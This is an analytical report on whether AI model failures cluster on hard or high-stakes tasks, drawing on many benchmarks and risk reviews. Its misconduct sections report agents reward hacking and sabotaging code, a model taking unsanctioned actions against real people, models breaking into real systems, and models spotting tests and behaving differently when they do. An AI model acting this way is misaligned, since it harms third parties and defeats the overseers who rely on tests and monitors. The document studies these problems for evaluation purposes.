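A system that could tell which problems were hard for it could pass them to a person. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether models can recognize hard problems, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. The 38 models attempted each problem in several versions, five times per version. Some versions contained an irrelevant passage. In a separate conversation, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

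| Model's own difficulty rating | Correct, original problem | Correct, with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

On the original problems, accuracy was flat across the two easiest-rated groups and fell sharply only in the hardest-rated one. Failures therefore clustered on the problems that models rated hardest, but the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Average accuracy per problem ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%, and the ratings captured little of that variation. Even in the easiest-rated group, the model failed all ten attempts at the original problem in 14% of model-problem pairs.

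These ratings would be a poor way to decide which answers to check. The hardest-rated group contains 17% of the pairings and about 27% of the errors, so someone who checked only those answers would miss nearly three quarters of the errors. About 45% of the errors are in the two easiest-rated groups.

The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. The effect was also larger on the easiest-rated problems when measured in odds. The passage cut the odds of a correct answer by half in that group and by only about a quarter in the hardest-rated group. It narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two groups from 28.5 points to 17. A benchmark of cleanly written problems could therefore exaggerate how strongly failures cluster on hard cases in actual use, where questions often contain irrelevant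 details.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. When Akimitsu left out those pairs of model and problem, the trend shrank by about a quarter and was no longer significant at the 5% level. With only 60 problems, the evidence that distraction does more harm on problems rated easy is suggestive at best. The evidence that it does harm on average is much stronger, since 37 of the 38 models did worse with the passage.

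### Questions that look easier than they are

Errors can also peak on questions that don't look hard. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses questions about words that a document defines in its own way. For example, a distribution agreement might define "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. A model that sees a later clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks, but not the definition, may wrongly conclude that the clause also covers similar names.

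For their controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked models about the words without showing the definitions:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, errors | GPT-6 Astra, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |

Both models did worst on familiar words with a new meaning, not on the invented words, which were rarer. An evaluator who scored difficulty by word rarity would find little clustering of errors on the hardest questions, or even more errors on the easier ones, although the errors are heavily concentrated on one type of question.

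These errors come from missing information, not a lack of ability. Adding the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on a larger set of these questions from 70% to 97%. A lawyer who saw only the one clause might make the same mistake, though a careful lawyer would look for the definitions. In real contracts, adding the definition fixed only about half of the errors. But a model drafted the answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13, so some of the remaining errors may be faults in the questions.

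The models also tended to fail the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra failed, compared with 29% if their errors had been unrelated. Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash again helped little. For 41% of its errors, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts, and a majority vote over those attempts corrected only 38% of its errors. How difficult a question is for other models therefore seems to be a good predictor of how difficult it will be for a given model, even when a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the question is hard.

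Wu and Xiao gave a small open-weight model the answer key, but not the definitions, and recorded the probability it assigned to the right answer. Given one question that DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong and one it got right, this score ranked the first as harder 85% of the time. The score also worked for ordinary words, so it reflects general difficulty for models. An evaluator could use it to sort items into difficulty bands with little compute and without running the tested system.

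Models also tend to fail the same image questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in each of three runs. If each model had failed 60% of the items independently of the others, all eight would have failed the same item less than 2% of the time. Accuracy was lowest on counting, between 4.6% and 27.5%. These failures cluster strongly on items that are hard for models, though some of the 461 items could have wrong answer keys.

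### Dangerous errors in radiology

There is much less evidence on whether failures cluster on high-stakes cases. The building-regulation test found no strong clustering. ChatGPT Health's under-triage was concentrated on emergencies, but it came from only two scenarios. NOHARM and UtilityBench mainly rank systems by harm or utility and don't compare failure rates at different levels of stakes.

RadSaFE-200, the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, comes closer because a radiologist labelled each answer option as high-risk or not. Of its 200 questions, 104 come from one published set, 65 come from another and 31 are new. One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel in the chest. Two of the three wrong diagnoses are high-risk because they would lead to different treatment. The third is a closely related condition and wouldn't change the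 treatment by itself.

The radiologist assigned high-risk labels to 289 of the 865 options before any model answered. At least one option was high-risk in 138 of the 200 questions. Wind and colleagues then ran 34 open-weight models, with between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, in six set-ups:

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors, share of answers | High-risk errors, share of errors |
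|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| References from a single look-up | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| References from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As much reference text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

The radiologist wrote each explanation knowing the right answer, so a hospital couldn't expect results as good as those in the second row. Those results still show that most of the dangerous errors disappear when a model has the right information.

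For comparison with the last column, picking a question at random and then one of its wrong options at random would give a high-risk option about 45% of the time. When models were given only the question, 45% of their errors were high-risk, about the same as chance, and the other set-ups differ from that figure by only a few points in either direction. On this measure of severity, RadSaFE-200 shows no clustering overall. Two opposite effects could still be cancelling out, for instance if models failed more often on questions with many dangerous options but chose those options less often than chance when they failed.

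The rate of high-risk errors varies by subject much more than the overall figure suggests. When given only the question, models got 32% of musculoskeletal questions and 30% of cancer questions wrong. But 9.1% of their answers to the musculoskeletal questions were high-risk errors, compared with 22.7% for cancer. Each group has only about 40 questions, and a question can belong to several groups. Even so, a hospital that compared only error rates would think the models were about equally safe for both subjects.

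### The fifteen worst questions

High-risk errors were concentrated in a small share of the questions. Wind and colleagues ranked the questions by the share of models that made a high-risk error when given only the question. In the worst 15, this share ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%, averaging 73%. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the test but account for 46% of its high-risk errors. All 34 models answered the same two of these questions incorrectly.

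Choosing the worst questions after seeing the results exaggerates how concentrated the errors are, because some questions will look bad by chance. If all 138 questions with a high-risk option were equally likely to produce a high-risk error, and the 34 models erred independently, the worst 15 questions would still have an average high-risk error rate of about 29% and account for about 18% of the high-risk errors.

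The models don't err independently, since many belong to the same families. If the 34 models were equivalent to only ten independent ones, luck would raise the average for the worst 15 to about 39% and their share of the high-risk errors to about 25%. The observed figures are 73% and 46%, so luck can't explain most of the concentration.

A second check is to pick the questions in one set-up and measure them in another. When the same models received references from a single look-up, the average high-risk error rate on those 15 questions fell from 73% to 61%. High-risk errors also became rarer on the test as a whole, so the drop need not come from having picked the worst results. The 15 questions still accounted for 48% of high-risk errors. With the multi-step search, the average rate was 63% and the share was again 46%, so the concentration is stable across prompts.

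Neither check shows that the result would carry over to other models, because both used the same 34. A better test would use some model families to pick the worst questions, then measure the other families' error rates on those questions. Testing whether a similar share of radiology cases in general is this troublesome would require new questions.

Some of the 15 questions may also be faulty. On three of them, more than 60% of the models still made a high-risk error after reading an explanation that supported the answer marked correct. These questions may be unusually hard, but they could also have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Others look sound, such as one about a child's chest, where the high-risk error rate fell from 85% to zero with the explanation.

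Wind and colleagues ranked questions by high-risk errors, so a question could reach the top only if many models failed it and chose a dangerous option. Because this ranking selects for both difficulty and severity, the concentration of high-risk errors in a few questions isn't evidence that failures rise with stakes. It does show that a small set of recurring cases can cause much of the potential harm. A hospital could use this finding by writing a rule or supplying a reference for each such case.

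Voting among several models is a weaker safeguard when the models make the same errors. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models. When given only the question, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions, about a third of the questions the groups got wrong. Confidence also did not separate high-risk errors from correct answers very well. A confidence score based on how consistently a model repeated its answer averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

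All these results depend on one radiologist's labels. A second radiologist, who didn't see those labels, rated 69% of the options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.29. If the second radiologist rarely rated correct options high-risk, about 90% of the wrong options would be high-risk by that radiologist's labels. The severity test could then hardly show a difference between the models' errors and random ones, so its null result is fragile. The worst 15 questions are less sensitive to the disagreement, because the second radiologist agreed with 269 of the first one's 289 high-risk labels.

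### Work with a price

If a system completes 30% of the jobs in a benchmark built from paid work but earns 20% of the money, it tends to fail on the higher-paying jobs. The gap between the two shares is the severity tilt, with price used in place of stakes.

SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 1,488 software jobs worth $1 million in total. In some, the model writes code. In others, it acts as a manager and chooses the best of several proposals from freelancers. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), covers 240 projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. These are the figures for the best system in each original study, with SWE-Lancer's taken from its public set:

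| Work | System | Share of jobs completed | Share of money earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, writing code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Lancer, choosing proposals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.9% | 57% |
| Remote Labor Index | Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |

The coding result shows no clear association between failure and price. With about 240 jobs, chance could easily produce a gap of one or two points. Among the management jobs, the failed ones were cheaper on average. But the management jobs were worth about $265,000 in total, and the highest fee in SWE-Lancer was $32,000. One job at that price would be 12% of the total, so a single success could create a gap of the size observed.

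The six successes on the Remote Labor Index earned a share of the money half as large as their share of the projects. This is weak evidence that failures cluster on expensive work, because there were so few successes and a few large projects held much of the money. The average project paid about $600, but the median was only $200. Six projects picked at random would usually miss most of the large ones and earn less than 2.5% of the money, even though they make up 2.5% of the projects. The six successes paid about $290 each on average, more than the median project.

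Price also reflects a job's length and difficulty. A large project costs more because it takes longer, and METR's results show that failure rises with length. In SWE-Lancer, the client often raised the fee when nobody solved a problem, so the price partly reflects how hard people found it. If failures did rise with price, either could be the cause. An evaluator could separate these effects by comparing jobs that took people the same time but paid different amounts. Even that comparison would show only whether failures are more common on work that clients value more.

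These results date from 2025. A system that completed 40% of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would have 96 successes instead of six. That would be enough to compare success rates among cheap, mid-priced and expensive projects. Those rates would be more informative than total earnings because one large fee couldn't dominate them.

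## When the failure is misconduct

Most of the failures measured so far are wrong answers or unfinished work. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser, can also cheat on a task, exceed its permissions or hide what it has done. Evaluators have to measure such misconduct separately because it isn't only a lack of ability. An agent that cheats could have stopped and reported that it was stuck, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong may be unable to do better. More capable models therefore avoid many errors but don't necessarily commit less misconduct.

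A pass-or-fail score can hide misconduct, because an agent may misbehave and still complete the task. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent finishes 70 tasks honestly and 10 by cheating, gives up honestly on 15, and exceeds its permissions on 5 without finishing. Its pass rate is 80%, but its honest pass rate is 70% and its misconduct rate is 15%.

Misconduct also varies in severity. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. An agent that leaves its permitted workspace and openly reports it would be high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

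*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers in staged scenarios. Such examples can show what models are capable of, but not how often they misbehave or whether they do so more on hard or high-stakes tasks.

### When the average is enough

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. The only thing that matters then is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the system starts behaving badly, its developer can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

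The formal version considers a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain on the results. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always behaves well, to roughly

**ρ × k × √T**

The cost of decision t is the gap between behaving well from t onwards and making the system's actual decision at t but behaving well afterwards. These costs add up to the shortfall because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the difference between always behaving well and what the system actually did. For some simple kinds of model, retraining provably keeps this sum within a multiple of √T. Neural networks don't meet the proof's conditions, so Christiano gives only an informal argument that they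 should behave similarly.

If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant factor is 1, the shortfall over 10,000 decisions is 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can lose a million units, that 0.01 becomes 10,000 per decision, which is too large to be reassuring.

The expected-loss formula still holds in high-stakes settings, but an ordinary test may miss rare acts that account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a system makes ordinary errors in 4% of cases, each with a loss of 1, and once in 100,000 cases does something that causes a loss of 1 million. The ordinary errors add 0.04 to the expected loss per case, and the rare acts add 10, 250 times as much. Yet 99% of tests with 1,000 cases would contain no such act.

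Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on both the task and the safeguards. Using the same coding agent may be low-stakes where engineers can undo its changes and high-stakes where it can delete the only copy of a database. Low-stakes settings can also be dangerous. Christiano describes a world where every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things go badly wrong because people can't understand what each step is doing.

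### Cheating on hard tasks

Evaluators say a model is reward hacking when it gets a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

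Cheating on this scale can distort measurements of ordinary failure. If an agent passes 25% of hard tasks and 16% of those passes are cheats, it has honestly solved only 21% of the tasks. If agents cheat less on easy tasks, counting cheats as passes makes the failure rate appear to rise less steeply with difficulty than it does. The 16% may also be too low, because evaluators can count only the cheating they detect.

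The figure is a share of successes, not of attempts, so on its own it doesn't show that cheating rises with difficulty. Suppose an agent passes by cheating on 4% of attempts at every level of difficulty, and honestly solves 92% of easy tasks and 21% of hard ones. Cheating then accounts for about 4% of its successes on easy tasks and 16% on hard ones, even though it cheats at the same rate on both.

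Cheating per attempt could plausibly still rise with difficulty, since an agent that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. Faulty tasks would add to the effect, because some, including a few in Terminal-Bench 3, can be passed only by defeating the checker. But cheating could also fall with difficulty if cheating on the harder tasks takes more skill than the agent has.

A better study would report the rate of cheating per task attempt in each difficulty band, counting cheating that failed. It would define the bands by how long the tasks take people, and report impossible tasks separately. It would make the checkers equally easy to exploit in every band, because otherwise a difference in cheating might only reflect a difference in opportunity.

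### Whether errors become less consistent

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined whether models fail in a consistent way or erratically. *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, a newsletter's account of the research, describes tests of reasoning models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software problems and safety evaluations. The researchers split each model's error into bias, which is the systematic part, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. They then calculated

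**incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)**

Suppose two systems both fail 20% of the time on 100 questions. The first always fails the same 20, so it has no variance and its incoherence is zero. The second fails each question one time in five. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and its incoherence is 80%.

On every type of task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer, while accuracy barely changed. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks but less coherent on hard ones. The researchers also trained neural networks of different sizes to imitate a simple procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. The larger networks learned the procedure faster, but their bias shrank more quickly than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was erratic.

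Incoherence is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when a model improves. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, its incoherence rises from 25% to 50%, although it makes far fewer errors and varies less between attempts. The newsletter's statement that larger models became "less reliable" on the hardest questions therefore doesn't follow from higher incoherence alone. The link between incoherence and reasoning length is also hard to interpret, because models tend to reason for longer on questions they find difficult. All the named models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

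When misconduct is inconsistent, a clean test is less informative. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single run and a 51% chance of passing three. A majority vote over several attempts can correct an erratic wrong answer, but it can't restore a file that one of those attempts deleted. Erratic failures are not necessarily safer than consistent ones, which an evaluator has a good chance of seeing before release.

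### What difficulty means for a safety question

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied IRT to 192 models' responses to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. Some test whether models refuse harmful requests. Others test whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, or whether they tell the truth. A response counts as correct if the benchmark rewards it.

On a benchmark of harmful requests, the "ability" that IRT estimates is largely readiness to refuse, so a difficult item is one that only the strictest models refuse. On a benchmark that penalises unnecessary refusals, a difficult item is a harmless request that only the most willing models answer. Any of these models can write a refusal, so failing such an item reflects how the model tends to behave more than its skill.

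Difficulty in this sense doesn't measure stakes either. Models may comply with a request because it is borderline and would do little harm, or because its wording hides a serious purpose. If failures rise with difficulty on such a benchmark, the evaluator still needs separate stakes scores to know whether the increase matters.

The analysis estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then examined how these abilities were related across the 134 models with complete results. Three underlying factors together explained 77% of the variation, while a single factor explained only 47%.

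| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. If an average safety score included more benchmarks that reward refusing than benchmarks that reward answering, a developer could therefore raise it by making a model refuse more of everything. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

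The evidence against a single safety score is strong, but the number of factors and their names are less certain. Two factors alone explained 69% of the variation, and one version of the test for choosing the number of factors selected two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks that score responses by searching for particular strings of text, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that models should refuse, so it is an odd fit for a factor called truthfulness. The researchers caution in their summary that the names need more validation.

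Anyone looking for clustering in such data should estimate difficulty separately for each kind of behaviour, because an item that is hard for a permissive model may be easy for a strict one. The items excluded from the statistical model are also worth checking. Removing unanswered questions and those on which all models had the same result left 5,067 of the 5,255 items. A harmful request that every model fulfilled would be removed, although it might be the most worrying item in the set.

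### Stakes and opportunity

The stakes of an agent's failure depend on what the agent can reach, which may not be apparent from the task. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Failure at this exercise would ordinarily harm nobody, but AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model pressured a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

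The observed rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. This interval describes repeated runs of one exercise, with the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models switched off. Like the two emergency scenarios in the ChatGPT Health study, it doesn't show how common the problem is in other cases.

The choice of denominator can change a misconduct rate greatly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them in an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as severe or worse.

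Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, which is roughly 2,500 times lower. Anthropic doesn't present either figure as a misconduct rate, but a reader could calculate both. The difference comes mainly from adding transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to break into anything. An estimate of how the model behaves when it has the opportunity should include only runs in which it had one in the denominator. Even 141,000 may be too many, since it includes every transcript in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible.

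The wider search also depended on a simple first scan for signs of internet access, which passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. That is a sensible way to search so much text, but it could miss misconduct that left no such signs.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluators usually can't give a model real opportunities to cause a disaster, so they stage them. More dramatic scenarios may look more like tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

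In 96% of runs, the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, which leaves little evidence about how it behaves when the thought doesn't arise. If a model is suspicious in a share a of test runs and its overall misconduct rate is m, its misconduct rate in the other runs could be as high as m / (1 − a). With a suspicion rate of 96% and a measured misconduct rate of 1%, that limit is 25%. The 96% would matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, and considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it.

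Suspicion can even reverse the apparent association between misconduct and stakes. In this hypothetical example, the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and high-stakes scenarios make it more suspicious:

| Scenario | Runs in which it suspects a test | Misconduct when suspicious | Misconduct when not suspicious | Measured misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes | 20% | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |
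| High-stakes | 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |

When the model isn't suspicious, it misbehaves twice as often at high stakes, but its measured misconduct rate is less than half as large there. An evaluator who saw only the last column would conclude that the model misbehaves less when the stakes are higher. Looking only at runs in which the model isn't suspicious would help, but there may be few of them. If there were 40 such runs out of 1,000 and the model behaved well in all 40, its misconduct rate in such runs could still be about 7%. Those runs may also come mainly from the least dramatic scenarios.

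Models don't always behave better when they believe a situation is artificial. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that would never knowingly attack a real company might do so if it thinks the company is fictional. Tests that a model believes are artificial could therefore overstate its misconduct in settings it recognises as real, although the models' belief did not protect the companies affected in these incidents.

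The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The lower misconduct rate could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Evaluators could separate these explanations by varying realism and stakes independently, so that each level of stakes has both convincing and obviously artificial versions. If the difference between models disappears in the convincing versions, awareness becomes the more likely explanation.

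Unusual patterns of answers may also reveal that a model is behaving differently in a test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question, only to one category of harm, or only to questions containing a trigger phrase. A statistical check for models that failed easy items but passed hard ones flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of the runs with caution throughout, because the answers looked like the normal answers of a stricter model.

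A second check compared the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate and caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. This second check works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. The first check had a false-positive rate of 10%. If one audited model in 100 were selectively cautious, only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish misconduct. Models that have learned to hide the difference may be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

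Test results can also be misleading when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A model could have learned to respond well in familiar test scenarios but still behave worse in unfamiliar ones.

Watching what agents do in actual use avoids some of these problems, since the opportunities for misconduct are real. Companies commonly have one language model review another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A fall in recorded misconduct could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that monitors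 are catching less. Monitors in METR's assessment caught more than 80% of misconduct, according to URIBurner's summary, but the scenarios were artificial and may not resemble what agents do in practice.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examined misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that its models cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February, but wrote that the evidence could still support a rating of very low.

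Anthropic bases its case on more than test scores. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment in all contexts would probably have been noticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. But it acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Such misalignment would be an extreme form of clustering, with a low average across the tests and serious failures in contexts the tests didn't cover.

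Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

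METR's review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning and made no new measurements. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions during the publication review.

METR and Anthropic agree on the rating, but METR's reason for it, the model's limited capabilities, is less likely to hold for later models. Limited capabilities make misconduct less likely to cause harm and any harm less severe, but they are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. A more capable successor with the same misconduct rate could therefore pose a much higher risk.

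## From a test result to the risk in actual use

An average score can understate the risk in actual use if most of the test cases are easy. Test results can also overstate the risk, because many benchmarks are harder than ordinary use, and in ordinary use people check answers and keep some cases away from the system.

### Predicting severe errors from easy questions

Wang tested whether errors on easy questions predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The 10,000 questions in ERRORQUAKE cover eight subjects and five tiers of difficulty. The two easiest tiers contain simple factual questions. The two hardest include trick questions and questions that require combining several facts. Wang intended these to lead models to make up answers and state them confidently. On the severity scale from 0 to 4, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim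 scores 3, and an invented statute or court case scores 4.

The prediction uses a formula from the study of earthquakes:

**log₁₀ N = a − b × m**

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. The value of a sets the overall number of errors, and b sets how quickly they become rarer as severity rises. If a model makes 200 errors with a severity of at least 1 and b is 0.9, the formula predicts about three (200 / 10^1.8) with a severity of at least 3.

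Wang fitted this formula to each of the 21 open-weight models' errors on the two easiest tiers, then used it to predict how many errors with a severity of at least 3 each model would make on the two hardest. The prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 models and within that factor for the other four. It was not too high for any model.

The predictions failed both criteria that Wang had registered in advance for this experiment. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the criterion of 0.75. The share of predictions within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count was 19%, below the criterion of 65%. Errors on easy questions therefore gave a weak indication of which models would make a greater number of severe errors on hard ones, but not of how many each would make.

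The value of b was almost the same on easy questions (0.92) as on hard ones (0.96). Errors of every severity were more common on hard questions, by roughly the same factor. This is evidence that severe failures become more frequent as difficulty rises, but not that a typical error on a hard question is worse than one on an easy question.

The benchmark's design may account for some of the result. The hardest tiers are designed to provoke fabrications, and fabrications make up the top of the severity scale, so a jump in severe errors was likely. A language model wrote all the questions, and about 6% of them were in the wrong tier and had to be replaced.

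The severity scores are also noisy. Language models judged the answers, and the reliability of one judge's score was only 0.37, rising to 0.55 for the average of two. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges gave a score of 3 or higher to every answer that a person rated that high, but the person agreed with only 22% of the judges' scores of 3 or higher. If judges exaggerate more on hard questions, correct predictions would look too low. Two of three preregistered robustness checks also failed, one narrowly. In the other failed check, merging the nine severity levels into five produced a ranking of models by b that had a correlation of just 0.16 with the original.

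Wang also converts the results into severe errors per million queries, ranging from about 3,000 for Llama 4 Maverick to about 63,000 for Gemma 3 4B, although Gemma made fewer errors overall. These projections assume that people ask the same mix of questions as the benchmark, where 40% come from the two hardest tiers. If those tiers made up 4% of real questions and accounted for nearly all of a model's severe errors, the true number would be about a tenth of the projected one.

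### Tests that are harder than the work

Selecting items that models fail can make a system look far worse than it is, as the grammar sentences in M-GATE showed. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer calls to a utility company, shows the effect of deliberately choosing long tasks. Its developers ran an agent on calls containing one to four requests, then used the results to pick 100 difficult calls from 2,008 possible combinations:

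| Requests in the call | Successes in the trial runs | Success rate | Calls in the final benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 112 | 84% | 0 |
| 2 | 29 of 39 | 74% | 6 |
| 3 | 32 of 51 | 63% | 30 |
| 4 | 27 of 106 | 25% | 64 |

At these rates, the agent would complete about 40% of the benchmark's calls, and probably fewer, because the developers favoured the difficult combinations. At a company where 90% of callers make one request and the rest make two, the same agent would complete 83%. The benchmark's average would greatly overstate how often the agent fails such a company's callers.

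### What people ask for

To find out whether a benchmark is harder than ordinary use, researchers need data on real requests. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million exchanges through its programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the conversation had succeeded.

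| November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the task would take a person | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation from a straight line. The average times suggest that many real requests are substantial, though a few very long tasks can raise an average a lot.

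Failures did become more common on longer tasks. In the API data, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those over five hours. If we assume that tasks in these groups took half an hour and five hours, each doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.2. The corresponding figures from METR's tests were 1.5 and 1.8, for different models. Success varied even less with the education needed to understand a request. On Claude.ai, it fell from 70% for requests that someone without a high school education could understand to 66% for those at college level.

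The slope is gentler partly because people choose which tasks to give a model. METR gives every model the same tasks, but users can avoid those they expect to go wrong. Appel and colleagues point out that observed success rates then overstate what the model could do on the full range of tasks. The observed rates are still suitable for estimating present harm, because a model can't fail at tasks it is never given. But that estimate may become outdated as models improve. Users may bring harder versions of the same tasks, so the failure rate could stay the same while the stakes rise.

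Conversation also helps because a user can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. This may explain why success fell more slowly on Claude.ai than in the API data, which contains only single exchanges.

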